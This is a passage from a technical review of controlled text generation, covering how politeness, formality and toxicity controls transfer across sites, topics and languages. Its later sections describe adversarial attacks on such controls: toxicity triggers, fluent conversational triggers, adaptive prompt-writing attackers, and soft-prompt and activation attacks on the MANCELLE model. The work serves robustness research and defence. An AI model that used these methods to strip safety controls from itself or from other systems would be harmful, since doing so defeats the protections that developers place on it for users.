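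The meaning of "positive" changed along with the platform. In Civil Comments it means toxic, but in this test only hate speech counted, so merely offensive posts were negative examples. If half of the negative examples were offensive, a classifier that recognized all toxic posts but couldn't tell hateful ones from offensive ones would have an AUC of 0.75. The new definition therefore probably explains only part of the drop.

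Control can work on a new platform even where a classifier built from the same data scores poorly. DExperts and Goodtriever both used Civil Comments and made continuations of web text less toxic, partly because they compare toxic with non-toxic comments, which cancels much of the news comments' style. *CausalDetox* (2026) reports that a steering vector built on one hate speech collection, ToxiGen, reduced toxicity on another, Implicit Hate.

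The training method can also affect how well a model handles new data. *Text Detoxification* (2025) tested models that rewrite toxic sentences on two collections they had not trained on. A model trained partly with reinforcement learning handled the new text better than one that had only supervised finetuning on the full dataset. It also outperformed an older system, DetoxLLM, on DetoxLLM's own data.

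### Politeness and formality on other sites and topics

For politeness, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues trained a classifier on each half of their corpus and tested it on both:

| | Accuracy on Wikipedia | Accuracy on Stack Exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on Wikipedia | 83.8% | 67.5% |
| Trained on Stack Exchange | 75.4% | 78.2% |
| Human raters | 86.7% | 80.9% |

Testing a politeness classifier on a different site from the one it was trained on lowered accuracy by 8 to 11 percentage points, even though both sites contain English requests of the same form and the test left out the middle half of the politeness scale. On the new site, a classifier that used politeness strategies, such as thanks and apologies, scored only about 3 points higher than one that counted words.

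Formality classifiers can become less accurate when the topic changes, even within one site. The first classifier Rao and Tetreault used was trained on sentences from all parts of Yahoo Answers, and its correlation with human ratings on GYAFC's two topics was only 0.38. Their improved classifier reached 0.56, but it needed another 5,000 ratings for each topic.

GYAFC covers two topics, so a system could be trained to rewrite sentences about entertainment and then tested on sentences about relationships. Rao and Tetreault trained and tested within each topic, and no later study seems to have measured this transfer. *Domain Adaptive Text Style Transfer* (2019) studied a larger change, from GYAFC to Enron emails, but gave its models about 6,000 labelled sentences from the emails. It therefore measured how well models adapt to a new domain when given examples from it, which is easier than rewriting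 without any.

### Formality in new languages

Translation is convenient for testing control across languages because many languages mark formality in pronouns and verbs that a program can check. Liu and Niehues (2023), in *How Transferable are Attribute Controllers on Pretrained Multilingual Translation Models?*, compared two ways of controlling NLLB-200, a translation model for 200 languages. They used the 600-million-parameter version of the model and, for each language, 400 labelled sentences at each level of formality.

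Finetuning produced one model for formal translations and another for informal ones. Classifier guidance applied PPLM's method to translation and left the model unchanged. The classifier might work in a new language because multilingual models represent similar content in similar ways across languages.

The table shows average accuracy over formal and informal requests, so a system that ignored the request would score 50%. For the last three languages, the controls had learned only from German, Spanish, French, Hindi and Italian:

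| Target language | Labelled examples? | Guidance | Finetuning | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | yes | 92.3% | 100.0% | not reported |
| Italian | yes | 59.1% | 99.0% | not reported |
| Portuguese | no | 82.4% | 75.3% | 91.6% |
| Russian | no | 82.8% | 89.7% | 96.5% |
| Korean | no | 64.4% | 57.4% | 66.8% |

Finetuning clearly outperformed guidance when it had examples of the target language. Guidance did badly in Italian because the base model used the formal form only 3.2% of the time, and guidance raised this to just 18.7%. In the new languages, guidance did better in seven of nine comparisons, which used different sets of training languages. But Liu and Niehues also tested a smaller translation model trained from scratch, and finetuning did better in six of nine comparisons with that model. Korean, the most distant language, was the only one in which guidance did better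 in every comparison.

An average over formal and informal output can hide a control that works in only one direction. After finetuning on Spanish alone, the model for informal text produced informal Portuguese less often than the base model did (28.7% compared with 52.3%). Korean poses a further difficulty because it has several levels of formality, and a control trained on two levels has no clear way to map onto them. Finetuning on 400 labelled Korean sentences reached 86.5%, well above every method that did not use them.

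New source languages caused much less trouble. Controls trained on translations from English also worked on translations from other languages, and finetuning reached at least 88.5% accuracy in every case. This makes sense because the words that mark formality are in the output.

For Bengali, a speaker rated the translations from 1 (informal) to 3 (formal). The average was 2.69 without control. Requests for formal text gave 2.63 with either method, and requests for informal text gave 2.38 with guidance and 2.44 with finetuning. The published percentages are consistent with only 16 sentences per system, so they can't show which method is better.

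Liu and Niehues tested a change of domain only for grammatical gender. They trained on artificial sentences of up to seven words and tested on TED talks. Finetuning controlled gender more accurately than guidance but lowered translation quality, which guidance largely preserved.

### Instructions and shared features across languages

Newer models can often adjust formality in many languages without a separate control. Merx, Vylomova and Cohn (2026), in *Beyond "To whom it may concern"*, gave models a short description of each translation's purpose, such as a sarcastic message between friends. One model translated "I am glad that you agree" into French with the formal "vous" but used "tu" when given the description.

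A language model judge scored how well each translation suited its purpose, from 0 to 100. Descriptions raised the score of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, by an average of 16.9 points and helped in all but one of more than 50 languages. Among languages with plenty of training data, scores rose most for those whose grammar marks social distance, such as Japanese and Arabic. Scores rose little for languages with very little data, such as Zulu. The judge's scores correlated with those of native speakers at 0.82 in French but only 0.54 in Khmer, so the results are less certain for some of the languages where control is hardest.

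Small models had trouble with the translation task itself. The 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 failed on 45.5% of Javanese sentences with descriptions, up from about 7% without them. When it failed, it usually wrote in the wrong language or answered a question instead of translating it. Training it only on the 27-billion-parameter model's Ukrainian translations reduced the Javanese failures to 7.6%, so much of the problem was not specific to Javanese.

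Further training on translation can also weaken control. *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* (2026) found that before finetuning, Llama 7B was 98.2% accurate on informal forms when given five examples in its prompt. Accuracy tended to fall as translation data grew, with a correlation of −0.58 for one data source. A standard measure of translation quality barely reflected the loss. According to *Fine-Tuning LLMs for Translation* (2026), methods that protect a model's general abilities during such training do not preserve its ability to follow instructions about a translation.

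Some evidence suggests that models represent informality in a way that several languages share. Kialy, Shtarkberg and Klein (2026), in *A Universal Vibe?*, studied words with both a literal and a slang sense, such as "fire", in English, Hebrew and Russian. For each language, they listed the 100 features of Gemma 2 9B that responded most selectively to the slang sense. At one layer, ten features appeared on all three lists, compared with an average of less than one when the labels were shuffled. Steering with the shared features also changed formality in six other languages, including Japanese, Thai and Amharic. But more than 200 features appeared on only one list, so most of what the model uses to recognize slang is specific to one language.

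### Politeness and toxicity in new languages

Politeness has had a similar test, but only of how well models recognize it. For *TyDiP*, Srinivasan and Choi (2022) collected requests from Wikipedia editors in nine languages and had speakers of each language rate their politeness. A multilingual classifier trained only on English requests was 89.2% accurate in English and averaged 80.8% in the other languages, ranging from 66.8% in Russian to 86.8% in Hindi. In six of the nine languages, it was at least 10 points less accurate than people. Translating the requests into English first gave almost the same average, 80.1%. Srinivasan and Choi also found that a politeness classifier can't simply replace a formality classifier, although it tended to rate the formal version of a sentence as more polite.

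For toxicity, the multilingual tests of Goodtriever and DExperts remain the most direct evidence, since they measured the text that the controlled models wrote.

### Descriptions that were not in the training data

Control tokens are limited to a fixed list of values. *Attribute Alignment* (Yu, Yu and Sagae, 2021) avoids this limit by computing the control signal from the attribute's name. Its system could write about the military although "military" was not a label in its training data.

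In *PCFG-based Natural Language Interface Improves Generalization for Controlled Text Generation*, Zhang, Glass and He (2022) replace labels with whole commands. They generate these commands in many wordings with a probabilistic context-free grammar, a set of rules that build a sentence by choosing among alternatives at random. The rules might first pick the pattern "[polite opening] [verb] a [text type] with a [value] topic", then fill it in to make "Please generate an AG news report with a sports topic." Other choices produce a different command with the same meaning.

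They tested two methods with GPT-2. In the first, the model trains on texts with a command in front, as in conditional training. The second is a version of FUDGE whose classifier judges whether an unfinished text matches the command. These are the results on news articles:

| What was new | Measure | Command in front | FUDGE with commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording of the command | topic and length both correct | 50.5% | 82.6% |
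| Nothing | topic correct | 96.7% | 92.7% |
| Topic | topic correct | 22.2% | 3.8% |
| Topic, with extra training data on other topics | topic correct | 44.8% | 7.1% |
| Nothing | topic and length both correct | 61.2% | 91.4% |
| Combination of topic and length | topic and length both correct | 59.3% | 54.8% |

Training on varied commands helped with new wordings. Training FUDGE on 40 fixed templates instead of the grammar lowered its score on new wordings from 82.6% to 66.4%. A new topic was much harder, though the score of 22.2% was still well above the 0.9% of a model without control. Some failures were near misses, such as sports stories full of country names in response to a request for world news.

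FUDGE was much better than the simpler method on familiar combinations of topic and length but no better on new ones. Its classifier had learned to match commands to texts only for the pairs it had seen. In Liu and Niehues's experiment, only the language changed, and the classifier still had to recognize the same two levels of formality. Classifier guidance is therefore not generally more or less robust than training.

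These percentages are weak evidence of how modern instruction-tuned models would perform, because those models were trained on far more varied requests. It is also difficult to test such a model on a description absent from its training data, because that data is hard to search in full. A practical alternative is to describe the situation and let the model choose the formality, as Merx and colleagues did in their translation study. Across tests of formality and grammatical gender, this was 96% as accurate as giving the model an explicit label.

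Datasets can also define the same attribute word differently. *Casual as an Anchor* (Yu, Koh and colleagues, 2026) defines formal text strictly, by features such as cautious phrasing and passive constructions. GPT-4o classified only 98 of 1,000 "formal" sentences from GYAFC as meeting this definition. GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, scored an F1 of 0.06 for turning informal text into formal text after finetuning on GYAFC, and 0.88 after finetuning on 4,500 new sentences at three levels of formality. Most of the gain came from the stricter examples, since direct rewrites by GPT-4o without the middle level already gave 0.83. The new examples and the test used the same definition, so the low score for GYAFC mainly reflects a different definition of "formal". The same mismatch would arise if a user wanted a legal notice from a model that its developer had trained on tidied-up forum answers.

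### Tests for each attribute

Published tests cover the three attributes unevenly, and for politeness they mostly measure classifiers instead of generated text:

| Shift | Politeness | Formality | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| New topics or sites | classifiers, between Wikipedia and Stack Exchange | classifiers within Yahoo Answers; rewriting of emails with labelled examples; apparently not between GYAFC's two topics | classifiers and generated text |
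| New kinds of prompt | apparently untested | apparently untested | classifiers on GPT-3's answers to two sets of prompts |
| New languages | classifiers in nine languages | translation and steering | generated text in nine languages |
| New values or descriptions | apparently untested | translation from a described situation; rewriting to a stricter standard | new subjects of abuse, but only with added examples |

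## Control under adversarial prompts

An adversarial prompt is written or optimised to make a control fail. For example, a user might try to provoke a shop's polite chatbot into insulting them so they can post the reply online. How hard this is depends on what the adversary can do, which security researchers call the threat model. The weakest adversary can only send prompts from a fixed list. A stronger one writes prompts, sees the replies and tries again, as any user of a chatbot can. An adversary who has the model's weights can also use gradients to find an input that makes a chosen reply more likely, or change the model's activations directly.

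It also matters whether the adversary prepared the attack against the controlled model or against the same model without control.

### Old triggers against a new defence

In 2019, *Plug and Play Language Models* reported a test of PPLM, which adjusts a model's activations during generation. The researchers used ten triggers, mostly nonsensical strings of words that make GPT-2 write racist text. They generated 50 texts per trigger with PPLM and 50 without, and four volunteers labelled the texts as toxic or not. Without PPLM, 318 of the 500 texts were toxic (63.6%). With PPLM, only 23 of 500 were (4.6%), and no trigger produced toxic text more than 12% of the time. The test limited the adversary to these ten prompts.

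PPLM had no statistically significant effect on three ordinary prompts that named ethnic or religious groups, so it seemed to work much better against an attack than in normal use. This is probably because the researchers found the triggers with a program that searches for words that make GPT-2 without control more likely to produce toxic text. Such a trigger depends on how one particular model responds to an odd sequence of words. PPLM changes that response, so the trigger can stop working even if PPLM is weak against other prompts.

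These invented results show the problem:

| Prompt | Toxic texts without control | Toxic texts with control |
|---|---|---|
| A | 64% | 5% |
| B | 40% | 12% |
| C | 35% | 33% |

An adversary who can only test prompts on the uncontrolled model chooses A, and the defence appears to reduce toxicity to 5%. An adversary who can test them on the controlled model chooses C and succeeds 33% of the time. More generally, let h(t) be the controlled model's toxicity after prompt t, and let t₀ be the best prompt against the uncontrolled model. Then:

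h(t₀) ≤ maxₜ h(t)

Testing a model with old triggers shows how well control holds against those triggers, but a developer needs to know how well it holds against the worst prompt an attacker could write. An attack adapted to the defence gives a closer estimate, though no search can try every prompt.

*Leashing the Inner Demons* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2022) provides evidence that the old triggers are a poor test, because they failed to separate two methods that differed greatly on other toxic prompts. The paper's method finetunes a copy of GPT-2 on toxic text, then, among the original model's likely next tokens, favours those to which the toxic copy gives a low probability. With the same ten triggers, it produced 23 toxic texts out of 500, the same number as PPLM, though the exact tie is partly luck because Xu and colleagues used no human raters. On 5,000 of the most toxic prompts in RealToxicityPrompts,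 average toxicity on a scale from 0 to 100 was 49.2 without control, 46.0 with PPLM and 26.1 with the newer method.

### Triggers that read like conversation

A system can often block nonsensical triggers by rejecting messages with very high perplexity. In *Robust Conversational Agents against Imperceptible Toxicity Triggers*, Mehrabi, Beirami and colleagues (2022) therefore looked for attacks that fit into a conversation. They ran 100 ten-turn conversations between two copies of DialoGPT, a small chatbot based on GPT-2, with one copy sending an attack message on the third turn. The adversary could use the chatbot's token probabilities to search for triggers, and toxicity classifiers to choose among candidate messages.

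| Message | Approximate perplexity |
|---|---|
| Nonsensical trigger | 10,000,000 |
| Trigger from a search that also rewards fluency | 10,000 |
| Message chosen to fit the conversation | 160 |
| DialoGPT's ordinary messages | 39 |

Human raters judged the chatbot's reply toxic in about 20% of cases, roughly the same as with nonsensical triggers. When the adversary used only one classifier to choose its messages, two other classifiers measured similar levels of toxicity in the replies. This suggests the attack produced toxic text rather than merely exploiting one classifier's mistakes.

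The paper calls these triggers "imperceptible" in the sense that they read fluently. The attack worked best when the adversary chose the most toxic candidate message and worst when it chose the least toxic one, so a toxicity filter on the user's messages might still stop many of the successful attacks. The filter would also block harmless messages it misjudged as toxic.

Mehrabi and colleagues also built a defence that works on the chatbot's side:

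1. A Detoxify classifier checks the chatbot's reply.
2. If the reply is toxic, the system finds the word in it that contributed most to that judgment.
3. It finds the word in the user's message that did most to produce the toxic word.
4. It hides the user's word from the chatbot and generates a new reply, repeating the process if necessary.

By Detoxify's scores, the defence prevented every toxic reply. This is close to guaranteed, because the system keeps trying until Detoxify scores a reply as non-toxic. Hiding one word was usually enough, and no case needed more than three.

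The other tests are more informative. When the researchers wrote their own attacks, they got a toxic reply 10% of the time. One round of the defence reduced these replies by 70%. They also applied one round to GPT-2's continuations of the 100,000 prompts in RealToxicityPrompts. The number of toxic continuations fell by 81% when scored with Detoxify, which the defence also used, but by only 31% with Perspective API and 23% with another safety classifier. Much of the apparent benefit therefore depended on using the same classifier for defence and scoring.

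A simpler defence that changes the subject after a toxic reply was equally effective as measured by Detoxify, but human raters found its replies much less relevant to the conversation. This difference in relevance is the main argument for the more complicated method.

The adversary had prepared its attacks against DialoGPT without the defence, so this test has the same weakness as PPLM's. An adversary who knew about the defence could look for toxic replies that Detoxify misses. Mehrabi and colleagues also note that hiding single words may fail when no particular word makes a sentence toxic, as would be true of many polite insults.

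### An adversary that adapts to each model

The 2023 study of conditional pretraining by Korbak and colleagues used an attack that adapts to the model under test. Its models had learned from text with a "good" or "bad" token before each sentence, and the researchers put the good token before each model's replies. InstructGPT, an early instruction-tuned model from OpenAI, wrote the adversarial prompts in ten rounds. It used earlier prompts as examples, and the most successful ones were the most likely to be reused. The attack needed only the toxicity scores of the replies, not access to the model's weights. The researchers ran the attack ten times for each model.

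Even after ten rounds, the conditional model's replies were up to ten times less toxic on average than those of a model with standard pretraining. Unlikelihood training, which directly lowers the probability of toxic sentences, was much more robust than the conditional model. It also did well on a fixed set of difficult prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, but this robustness came with a serious loss of general ability.

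Models that had labels throughout pretraining resisted the attack better than models that had them only for the last 10% of training, and usually better than those that had them for the last half. The difference was especially clear in a separate test of leaking personal information, where a model with labels throughout leaked as much after ten rounds of attack as a finetuned model did after one.

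None of the methods stopped the adversary completely. Toxicity was still rising in the tenth round, so a longer attack would probably have raised it further. The reported score is an average over all the prompts the adversary had collected, including those that failed. A real adversary can discard the failures and reuse the best prompt, so these averages understate the risk.

### Keeping the control signal out of the text

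In conditional pretraining, the control token is in the same text stream as the prompt, so a hostile prompt can compete with it. Castillo and colleagues designed a model with a separate input for the control signal. They released it in 2026 as MANCELLE, in versions with 3 billion and 400 million parameters.

A model trained without style labels has to infer the style from the context. It averages its predictions over the possible styles, weighting each style a by p(a | x₁ … xₜ₋₁), its probability given the text so far. Whoever writes the context can change these weights, for instance by adding a few hostile lines.

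A model that receives the control signal a as an input uses p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁, a) and doesn't need the weights. This prevents one kind of attack, but a prompt can still interfere with the control because the probability also depends on the context. For example, a prompt can ask a question to which "thanks" would be an absurd reply, whatever the value of a.

MANCELLE has two connected networks. An encoder reads the control signal, and a decoder reads and writes the text. The decoder can read the encoder's output at every layer but can't change it. The signal is a list of features that the next stretch of text should or should not have. To create the vocabulary of features, the researchers took 65,536 features that a sparse autoencoder had found in Google's Gemma 3 4B, removed the unclear ones and grouped those with similar meanings. The 3-billion-parameter version of MANCELLE has 844 groups.

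During training, a program divides documents into segments of about 256 tokens and labels each segment with some of the features it contains and some that it lacks. The model learns to predict the segment from the preceding text and these labels. If C is the preceding text, Y the segment and F the signal, the most the model can gain from reading the signal is:

I(Y; F | C) = H(Y | C) − H(Y | C, F)

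Here H is the uncertainty that remains about the segment. If the preceding text revealed everything in the signal, the difference would be zero and the model would gain nothing by using the signal. The researchers therefore cut the documents at 15% of the segment boundaries and joined the pieces to different documents. At these points the preceding text is a poor guide to what follows, so the model has to rely more on the signal. In tests on models with about 400 million parameters, splicing made control 12.2% stronger at the highest setting but did not noticeably improve resistance to attack.

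By default, the model predicts the features of the next segment. A developer can replace these predictions with a signal computed from 144 texts, half of which contain the desired concept, or from a one-sentence description. At intermediate strengths, the system mixes the signal with the predictions.

### Attacks with text

Castillo and colleagues tested the model on 50 concepts from AxBench, the benchmark that compared instructions with steering vectors. A language model judge scored each concept's presence from 0 to 2. The adversary added text to the end of a user's request, trying to remove the concept from the reply while keeping the reply fluent. It could see the replies and adapt to each model.

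The researchers used two text attacks. In one, a language model proposed up to eight additions per concept and kept those that worked. In the other, they used reinforcement learning to train a separate attacker for each combination of model, method and concept. They counted a concept as broken if its score fell by at least 0.5 without a similar loss of fluency, and included only concepts that the control had clearly produced before the attack.

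| Model and control | Score before search | Score after search | Share kept | Concepts broken by trained attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MANCELLE-3B, signal from examples | 1.33 | 1.23 | 92% | 2 of 37 |
| MANCELLE-3B, signal from a description | 1.16 | 1.02 | 88% | 1 of 33 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, prompt | 1.24 | 0.32 | 26% | 37 of 39 |
| SmolLM3-3B, prompt | 1.22 | 0.24 | 19% | 36 of 38 |
| Retrained Pythia, instruction | 1.66 | 1.41 | 85% | 21 of 47 |
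| Retrained Pythia, list of attributes | 1.26 | 0.92 | 73% | 11 of 33 |

Qwen2.5-3B and SmolLM3-3B are stronger open models, trained on more than 10 trillion tokens, compared with about 500 billion for MANCELLE-3B. Uncontrolled replies score about 0.28, so the search removed nearly all the effect of prompting. The replies also became more fluent after the search, so the adversary got a normal, useful answer.

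This comparison may make prompts look weaker than they are in actual products. The researchers put the steering instruction at the start of the user's message and the attack at the end, so the model received two conflicting instructions that both appeared to come from the user. A product would normally put its instruction in a separate system message, and some developers train their models to give system messages priority.

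The Pythia rows test whether MANCELLE's training conversations could explain its robustness. MANCELLE was trained on about 361,000 conversations whose replies were written around a particular concept. Castillo and colleagues finetuned Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, on the same conversations and put the concept in the prompt, either as an instruction or as a list of attributes with levels.

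When given an instruction, the retrained Pythia produced the concepts more strongly than MANCELLE, and it still scored higher after the text search (1.41 compared with 1.23). Suitable training data can therefore give an ordinary prompt considerable resistance to a modest attack. The trained attacker did more damage, reducing Pythia's average score from 1.65 to 1.14, while the score of MANCELLE with a signal from examples fell only from 1.38 to 1.33. Pythia with an instruction also had an advantage over MANCELLE because it received the concept in the same form during training and testing.

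### Attacks with gradients

An adversary with gradients can optimise numerical vectors directly instead of choosing words. Castillo and colleagues added four such vectors, known as a soft prompt, to the end of each request. In the freer version, the vectors could represent inputs that no text would produce. In the restricted version, they had to be mixtures of the vectors for real tokens. The table shows concept scores after each attack, with the share of the original score in brackets:

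| Model and control | Free vectors | Mixtures of real tokens |
|---|---|---|
| MANCELLE-3B, signal from examples | 1.06 (81%) | 1.24 (91%) |
| MANCELLE-3B, signal from a description | 0.97 (81%) | 1.07 (92%) |
| Qwen2.5-3B, prompt | 0.56 (45%) | 0.63 (51%) |
| SmolLM3-3B, prompt | 0.41 (34%) | 0.61 (50%) |
| Retrained Pythia, instruction | 0.56 (33%) | 0.56 (33%) |
| Retrained Pythia, list of attributes | 0.44 (36%) | 0.51 (42%) |

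The retrained Pythia lost most of its control under the stronger attacks, so the data alone can't explain why MANCELLE resists them. Giving the free attack on MANCELLE four times as many optimisation steps did not make it more effective. In a smaller test with 20 concepts, replacing each mixture with the real token that had the largest share in it left the attack with almost no effect.

However, the attack used only four vectors, and longer text might lower the scores further. The free attack also had a restriction specific to MANCELLE. Each MANCELLE token supplies one vector at the input and 14 more at later layers, but the adversary could choose only the input vector. When the researchers let the adversary choose all 15, MANCELLE's score fell from 1.33 to 0.38, or 28% of its original value. More than a third of the numbers in the later vectors were outside the range for real tokens, so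 a user could not reproduce this attack by typing text, though someone running the model on their own computer could.

### A matched comparison at 400 million parameters

Pythia's pretraining text was different, so it is not an exact control. Castillo and colleagues also compared the 412-million-parameter version of MANCELLE with an ordinary 399-million-parameter model trained on the same documents. After the text and gradient attacks, MANCELLE scored 1.25 to 1.50 with a signal from examples, while no method on the ordinary model scored above 0.83. A 286-million-parameter model with the same decoder but no encoder gave similar results.

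This is good evidence that MANCELLE's design produces stronger control, but weaker evidence that it makes control more robust. The ordinary models kept about the same share of their original scores as MANCELLE did. They had little control to lose, since no method started above 0.91. The comparison also leaves out a model retrained with the concept in its prompt, which was MANCELLE's strongest competitor at the larger size.

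### What the separate input does not protect

An adversary who can change the model's activations can bypass the control signal. The researchers subtracted a direction for the concept from the activations and measured how much of the concept they could remove while keeping at least 80% of the original fluency. When MANCELLE-3B's control signal came from examples, the attack removed 39% of the concept score, compared with 51% to 65% for difference-of-averages steering vectors on the other models. Prompting resisted the attack better than MANCELLE did, losing only 11% on Qwen and 16% on SmolLM3.

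The model's own feature predictions may be another weakness, because they depend on the text. Castillo and colleagues acknowledge that an adversary might manipulate these predictions but expect this to require access to the weights. They ran their attacks at MANCELLE's highest control strength, where the developer's signal completely replaces the predictions in the reply. A system that used a lower strength to keep its text more natural might be easier to attack.

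MANCELLE is also less capable than the models it outperformed under attack. The 3-billion-parameter version scored 0.317 on a combined measure of knowledge, reasoning and coding, compared with 0.338 for finetuned Pythia, 0.431 for Qwen and 0.438 for SmolLM3. Its fluency score was 0.97 out of 2, compared with 1.57 for Qwen with a steering prompt.

The researchers attribute the small gap with Pythia to repeated training data, since MANCELLE-3B read the same documents almost ten times. But the 400-million-parameter version scored 0.154 and its matched control 0.221, although both trained on the same documents for the same number of steps. Some of the gap therefore probably comes from the model's design.

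The scores for concepts are also somewhat noisy. Three people rated 150 replies. Their ratings were identical to the judge's 60% of the time, while two people gave identical ratings 54% of the time. Errors of this size could affect small differences between methods, but are unlikely to explain the difference between keeping 92% of a score and keeping 26%.

None of these tests covered politeness, formality or toxicity. The concepts were mostly topics, such as rental services or loans and mortgages. In one example, MANCELLE answered a question about the price of Kobe beef in the language of investment. An attack that removes financial terms from such an answer is different from one that makes a courteous model insulting. The 844 groups of features also may not represent courtesy as well as they represent topics.

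Preventing toxicity means steering the model away from a concept. In tests without an adversary, this worked well when the researchers reversed a signal computed from examples. It failed when they described in a sentence what the model should avoid, because the description made the unwanted concept more prominent. A developer who entered "text that is not toxic" could therefore make the model's output more toxic.
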